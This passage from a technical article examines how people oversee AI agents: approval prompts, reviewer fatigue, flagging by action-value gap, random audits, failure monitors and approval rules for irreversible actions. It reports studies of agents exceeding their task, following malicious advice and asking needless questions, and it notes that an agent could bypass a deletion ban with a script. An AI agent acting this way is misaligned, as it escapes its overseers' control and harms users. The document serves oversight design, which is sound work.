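If false alarms make reviewers approve quickly, better-chosen flags should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) partly tests this. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied each action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

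| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's rules first, then the person | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The model's ten prompts included all seven excess actions, so 70% of the prompts concerned an excess action, compared with 39% when people saw everything. Yet people blocked no more excess actions than when they saw everything. They took longer over each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, perhaps because the easy decisions were gone. In the group that set rules, 81% of the rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

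The session was probably too short for fatigue to set in, so the study can't show how much reducing the number of prompts would help over a working day. Participants also had nothing at stake and may have liked some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed. Still, the result suggests that flagging the right action is not enough if the reviewer doesn't recognize what is wrong with it.

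### What people miss when nothing is flagged

An effective alarm can make people less careful when it is silent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation by having 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. An automatic check caught some of the faults and missed others. Passing a check differs from having a narrow action-value gap, but a reviewer could take either as a sign that all is well.

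People fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed the check (39%). They nearly always did some checking of their own, but in about a third of cases it was generic, such as rerunning an example that couldn't reveal the fault. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find misses.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a flag may improve attention to the next decision or two but not to the rest of the shift.

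People also need time to understand a problem. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Even the simple permission decisions took 8 to 12 seconds, longer than the five seconds assumed in the test protocol. A flag therefore has to come even earlier unless the robot can stop and wait. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it may be for a car on a highway, the system needs a safe automatic response while the person works out what is happening.

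### How many flags, and what to show with them

A builder can start by working out how many flags a reviewer has time to review well. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to study the camera image and compare the robot's options, and can spend a quarter of each hour on reviews, they can handle 30 flags an hour. The fleet of 12 robots described earlier would raise 4,320 an hour, so the builder has to both raise the threshold and combine neighboring flags into one request.

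The builder should lower the limit if reviewers start to miss errors. To check for this, the builder can plant known mistakes in the queue. Anthropic's experiment did so by changing only the text of a prompt, so that approving it never ran anything dangerous. About 100 planted mistakes early in shifts and 100 late in shifts would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 17% to 5%. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

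Each flag should show the proposed action, the main alternatives and the estimated outcome of each. The display could follow the driving test in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which showed a bar chart for every available action in each important state. Each chart broke the action's value into separate parts of the reward. For each of the warehouse robot's two aisles, one bar could show the chance of delivery and another the chance of bumping into a worker, provided that the builder had trained a harm critic. A single combined value could hide how the aisles differ on these two measures.

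Because the critic's estimates can be wrong, the display should also include evidence that doesn't come from the critic, such as the camera image or the exact change to a file. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. These developers may just be more careful, but the changes do give them something concrete to check. For some flagged decisions, the builder could hide the agent's choice and the estimates until the reviewer has picked an action, which would show how often the reviewer reaches the same answer independently.

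### Random checks of unflagged decisions

Once the agent is deployed, people can estimate how many mistakes the flags miss by checking a random sample of unflagged decisions, much as the builder did in the simulator. This requires a record of those decisions, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

If a share p of unflagged decisions are mistakes, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean checks needed to rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence:

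$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Suppose the warehouse samples 10,000 decisions a day for possible review and flags the 500 with the widest gaps. Over 30 days, that leaves 285,000 unflagged decisions. Reviewers find 600 mistakes among the flagged ones. The table shows what different random checks would establish with 95% confidence:

| Unflagged decisions checked | Mistakes found | Highest likely error rate | Most mistakes likely missed | Lowest likely share caught by flags |
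|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 2,850 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 285 | 68% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.39% | 1,125 | 35% |

If reviewers check ten unflagged decisions a day for a month and find no mistakes, the flags could still be catching only a sixth of all mistakes. Checking a hundred a day gives a much more useful estimate of that share but increases the reviewers' work by a fifth.

The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognizes every mistake in the sample. If reviewers catch only 40%, roughly the rate for hidden faults in the programming study, the builder needs about 750 clean checks instead of 300 to rule out an error rate of 1%. The builder can also measure the catch rate by planting mistakes. If reviewers catch 40 out of 100 planted mistakes, their true rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

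Reviewers shouldn't know which decisions were flagged, or they may look less carefully at the others. The builder can mix the random checks into the ordinary queue and display every item the same way. Each item should include several seconds of behavior before and after the decision, since a slow drift toward the glass door may not show up in any single step.

Reviewers should then learn what they missed. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their code had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants checked about as often as before but got better at recognizing the faults.

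## Applying the method to language-model agents

The warehouse robot chooses among three actions, and its critic estimates a value for each. A language-model agent writes its next action as text, such as a command, a tool call or a message. Suppose one works in the warehouse's office, reading orders, updating the stock database, emailing suppliers and paying invoices. To compute a gap for its decisions, the builder has to choose which actions to compare and then find a source of values for them, since many such agents have no critic.

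### Which actions to compare

Nobody can list every email the office agent might send, so the usual substitute is to sample several next steps from the agent itself, as *CARL* did with its web-searching agent. Sampling finds what the agent is likely to do, which can be very different from the worst it could do. If the agent would delete the order history in 1% of its attempts at some step, four samples have only a 4% chance of including the deletion. The builder would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

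The builder could add dangerous actions by hand or have another model propose some. But the agent can delete something at almost every step, so the gap between the best and worst actions would be large almost everywhere, as it was when the robot could always dump its load. Without the added actions, the gap covers only the agent's ordinary mistakes and leaves out what the agent might do if a malicious email tricked it into following an attacker's instructions.

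Two samples can also be the same action in different words. If two of four draft emails correctly order 40 pallets and the other two order 400, the gap in value between the best and second-best drafts will be near zero, because both order 40. The builder should therefore group samples by their effect before comparing them.

Unlike with the robot, a small gap can't show that the office agent's action needs no review, because a reviewer can write an action that was not among the samples. If all four samples pay the wrong supplier, the gap may be zero, but a reviewer who knows the right supplier could still correct the payment.

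### Running every alternative to the end

The most direct way to estimate the values is with Monte Carlo rollouts, which run the task to the end from each sampled step in a copy of the environment. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and the builder compares four alternatives at each step, with eight runs per alternative. That makes 32 runs per step and 1,600 for the task. A run from the first step takes 50 steps and a run from the last takes one, so the average is 25.5. The total is 40,800 agent steps, 816 times as many as in the original task.

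Eight runs still give a rough answer. The standard error of the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured over n runs, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With n = 8 runs per alternative and both rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, so only a difference of about 0.5 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 200 runs per alternative, or 40,000 for the task.

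A builder can save most of this work by measuring only the steps that the agent took. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs. They define V(h_t) as the chance that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with its remaining budget of steps. The damage done by step t is the drop

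$$\Delta_t=V(h_{t-1})-V(h_t)$$

In a predictable environment, this measures how much worse the step was than the agent's average choice at that point. It doesn't show which alternative would have been best.

Their search began with eight continuations from every fifth or tenth step. Where the success rate fell sharply between two of these points, it tested the midpoint and kept halving the interval. It then increased the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. The procedure averaged 331 continuations per failed run, including about 55 used solely to test language models' opinions about where the run went wrong. In simulated repeats, the search found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

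The method also needs an exact copy of the agent's situation. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct 74% of the runs they tried, and the others printed values that changed each time. Their agent worked without a network connection, but for the office agent, the builder would need a fake mail server, a fake bank and simulated suppliers that reply realistically. All this makes continuations better suited to checking or training a method that takes less computation than to deciding, while the agent waits, whether to call a person.

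### Evidence that a few steps decide the outcome

Research on language-model reasoning gave early evidence that a small part of a text can decide the result. Microsoft's technical report on its Phi-4 model (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", which are words or pieces of words that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. The search estimates that chance before and after a token by sampling many completions. Microsoft then used the pivotal tokens to train the model to prefer the better continuation.

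In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to whole sentences of a model's reasoning. They sampled 100 continuations with a sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote something different at that point. The difference between the two sets of final answers measures the sentence's *counterfactual importance*. Sentences that set out a plan or went back over an earlier step tended to have the most influence. Neither study involved an agent that acts on the world, so the researchers did not need to copy an environment.

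Shen and colleagues studied a coding agent that did act on its environment, trying each of 150 real software issues eight times. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never, so for most issues the choices that varied between attempts made no visible difference to the outcome. The researchers examined 47 failed runs on issues that the agent solved in two to six attempts.

In 17 of these runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several steps, so flagging a single step could not have shown a reviewer the whole problem. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. About 81% of the steps with the largest drops only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step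 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that search but in none of 32 from just after it.

A reviewer who looked only at edits would have intervened too late in most of these runs. But these results come from issues the agent sometimes solves. On the 28 it never solved, all of the agent's own alternatives seem to lead to failure, so the action-value gap would be near zero even where a person could have helped.

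### Training a value model on finished runs

A small model can learn to predict success from the record so far, which takes far less computation than running continuations. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to monitor coding agents. It reads the issue description and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on 11 runs per issue, labeled with the final result and the share of relevant tests that the code passed after each edit. The monitor adds less than 1% to the agent's computation.

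With the threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of the tokens. At 25%, it caught 68.3% and saved 49.0%. A version with 4 billion parameters did no better.

This monitor produces a failure score. The builder could get a gap from it by running each sampled alternative for one step in a copy of the environment and scoring the results. Four alternatives at each of 50 steps would take 200 agent steps instead of 40,800. But the monitor would have to detect differences between attempts at the same task, and there is evidence that similar monitors can't do this early in a run.

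Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested several predictors, including a monitor adapted from the one by Wang and colleagues, on 147,002 runs by coding agents. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same issue after 20,000 tokens. By then, 88% of the runs in their main data set had tried a test and 33% had changed code. The adapted monitor scored 0.50, which is chance. The predictors did better when the comparison mixed issues, because they could recognize hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the question of whether earlier monitors also benefited from recognizing hard tasks. One of those monitors scored 0.941 on a customer-service test when it could read the complete run.

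A value model that has mainly learned how hard a task is will give similar scores to every action within that task, so the estimated gap will be small even when the true gap is large. The monitor by Wang and colleagues may do better later in a run, since it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and its training included pairs of good and bad attempts at the same issue. Builders should check any such model's accuracy within individual tasks before using it to compute gaps.

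These studies also measured the effect of stopping a doubtful run and starting again. Wang and colleagues found that restarting with access to the old run's edits raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens. Restarting from scratch gave a success rate of 66.8%. Srinivasan and colleagues found that when the new attempt had to share the original token budget, letting the agent continue solved more issues with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and threshold.

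Restarting worked better when measured values determined when to do it. Shen and colleagues restarted their agent at points where their continuations had shown that a fresh start was worth more than going on. These restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. So the signal can be worth acting on when it is accurate, but the early predictors weren't accurate enough. The benefit of saved edits also suggests that a person who takes over from an agent should receive the work it has already done, although none of these experiments involved such a handover.

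### Asking a language model to rate the consequences

The builder can also have a language model read each proposed action and estimate how good its consequences would be. This requires no training or copy of the environment, and it works before the agent has done anything.

| Method | Work for a 50-step task with four alternatives per step |
|---|---|
| Run each alternative to the end eight times | 1,600 runs, or 40,800 agent steps |
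| Take each alternative for one step and score the result | 200 agent steps and 200 scores |
| Have a language model rate each alternative | 200 ratings |

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had six language models rate actions from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible). The models were choosing downloads on risky websites, picking bargains among online listings, and selecting a code change to fix a security hole. A second model advised them, sometimes helpfully, sometimes maliciously. The six models rated helpful advice 0.537 on average and malicious advice −0.473, so they could usually tell the two apart.

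In one study, language-model agents often followed malicious advice, which cut their success rates by an average of 41 percentage points. The researchers then had the model rate the advised action without seeing the adviser's argument, and they used a formula to set how far to trust the adviser based on that rating. This raised success under malicious advice by 36 points but lowered success under helpful advice by 17. The results suggest that, in oversight, the model rating an agent's action should see the situation and the action but not the agent's reasons, because an argument that misled the agent may also mislead the rater.

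The advisers in this experiment knew the best action and recommended either that one or a bad one, so the ratings only had to tell the best action from a bad one. Shen and colleagues set a harder test by having four language models read each failed run and name the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in success rate. The researchers measured the success rate before and after 95 of the named steps and found that it hadn't fallen at 64 of them. Two of the models also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did little better, since the success rate hadn't fallen at 5 of the 10 steps tested. A step that looks like a mistake in the record may not have lowered the agent's chance of success, so a builder who uses ratings should check a sample of them against continuations.

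Long records make the job even harder. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight language models could find the decisions a user should check. One test used 100 software projects in which the researchers had changed five documented behaviors without making any existing test fail. The models scored between 0.17 and 0.51 out of 1 for locating the changes. Another test used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. Given the record up to the objection, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions.

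The average for three of the models in the second test fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest. Sun and colleagues added 11 points on the longest records by sorting the evidence into a graph of what the agent was asked, what it did and how the system responded. Every session contained a decision that the user disliked, so these figures don't show how often the models would flag harmless decisions. They do suggest that builders shouldn't rely on a model to pick out what matters from the whole log at the end of the day.

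### Learning when to stop or ask

Some recent methods learn directly when someone should step in, without estimating action values. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns readable rules such as "the agent has repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed". The program searches combinations of 5,356 simple conditions for a set of rules that matches often in failing runs and less often in successful ones.

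A single match doesn't stop the agent. The system keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and changes at every step:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\times\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

X_t is 1 if any rule matches at step t and 0 otherwise, p is a reference rate of matches, and λ sets how strongly each step counts. The system stops the agent when the evidence, E, reaches 1/α. In the experiment, p was 0.78, λ about 0.33 and α 0.01, so each match multiplied E by about 1.066 and each step without a match multiplied it by 0.768. Reaching the threshold of 100 from the start of a run takes 73 matches in a row, and one step without a match cancels about four matches.

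The builder also sets two error budgets for the learning stage. Chen and colleagues allowed 10% of successful runs to match the rules too often and 60% of failing runs to match them too seldom. If those shares held exactly in new runs, the system would stop at most 11% of successful runs, which is the 10% plus an α of 1%.

The rules came from 180 runs of a small coding agent and were tested on 120 others. The system stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and it saved 34% of the tokens. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate of false stops could be from about 5% to 33%. The method suits an agent that is stuck and wasting money, but it is too slow to prevent a bad payment, which takes one step.

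In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) train an agent and an overseer together. At each step, the agent acts or asks, and the overseer trusts it or checks. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asks and the overseer checks at the same step. Both lose points for an unsafe action, and a smaller number whenever the agent asks or the overseer checks. In a simple grid world, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and checking. Considering only the current step, asking and checking together were therefore worthwhile if they lowered the chance of an unsafe move by more than 0.4 percentage points.

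Another test used 144 tool-use scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the guest list is unclear. The agent trained on 114 of them. On the other 30, it asked the overseer in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, averaged over ten training runs. A language model played the overseer, so the test did not include human fatigue or misjudgment. The scenarios also specified the probability and severity of each harm, and the agent learned from simulated accidents. A developer would have to supply that information for a real deployment.

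Letting an untrained agent decide when to consult a person can waste people's time. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five small language models that sometimes asked for clarification when a request was already clear. Four of them did so for 84% to 90% of clear requests. An instruction in the prompt increased the burden on a simulated overseer. The researchers could tell from those four models' internal activity that they had registered the request as clear, even though they asked about it. The study used a very simple task and models selected because they asked unnecessary questions, so the rates are little guide to agents in general. But the results show that an agent's question isn't necessarily a sign of doubt.

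### Approval rules for irreversible actions

A fixed rule needs no estimates. The builder lists the actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, paying money or publishing a document, and the system holds each one until a person approves it. The example here uses four decisions by the office agent. The values are the agent's percentage chances of finishing the task, which counts as finished once the database marks the invoice as paid.

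| Decision | Action values | Spread | Approval rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which order file to read | 85, 30 | 55 | No |
| Which of two bank accounts to pay | 90, 90 | 0 | Yes |
| Whether to delete an unneeded copy | 90, 90 | 0 | Yes |
| How to word an internal note | 90, 89 | 1 | No |

The gap is large for the choice of which file to read, but the rule doesn't flag that choice because reading is harmless in itself. Most of the coding agent's largest drops in estimated value were of this kind, and only 6% were edits. The rule does flag the payment, where the gap is zero because the reward doesn't count money sent to the wrong account. It also requires a person to approve a harmless deletion.

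A rule is the better choice when people can name the harm in advance, the software can recognize the action, and even one mistake would be unacceptable. The rule doesn't depend on how often the agent has made the mistake before, so it also covers actions that sampling would almost never find. The estimated action-value gap is more useful for ordinary steps that can send a task in the wrong direction, where a list of forbidden actions wouldn't help and there may still be time to recover.

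A rule that stops irreversible actions for review can share a review budget with a ranking by action-value gap. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible, and at that rate the rule would stop 80 of every 10,000 actions. If people can review 100, the other 20 reviews can go to the remaining actions with the widest gaps. But an agent that pays invoices all day would use up the budget on payments alone, and people would soon start to approve them by habit.

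The builder can reduce the number of approval requests by making more actions reversible. If deleted files stay in a recycling folder for 30 days and the system holds emails for ten minutes before sending them, people need to approve fewer deletions and emails in advance, provided that somebody checks them within that time. The rule can also exempt small payments to accounts that the company has paid before. The limit should apply to the day's total, because an agent could otherwise stay below it by splitting a large payment into several small ones.

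A rule also has to control an action's effect, not only its name. An agent barred from using the delete command could write and run a short program that deletes the same files. It is safer to enforce the rule where the effect occurs, so that the database blocks deletions and the bank blocks payments unless a person has approved them, whatever command the agent used.

The harms on such a list can also guide the estimates. Overman and Bayati's shared reward uses only a list of unsafe actions and penalties for asking and checking, not the agent's original task reward. In the office, the builder could train a separate harm critic on the same list and use it to decide which payments a person examines closely. If the critic is wrong, a payment may be reviewed too briefly, but it still can't go out without approval.
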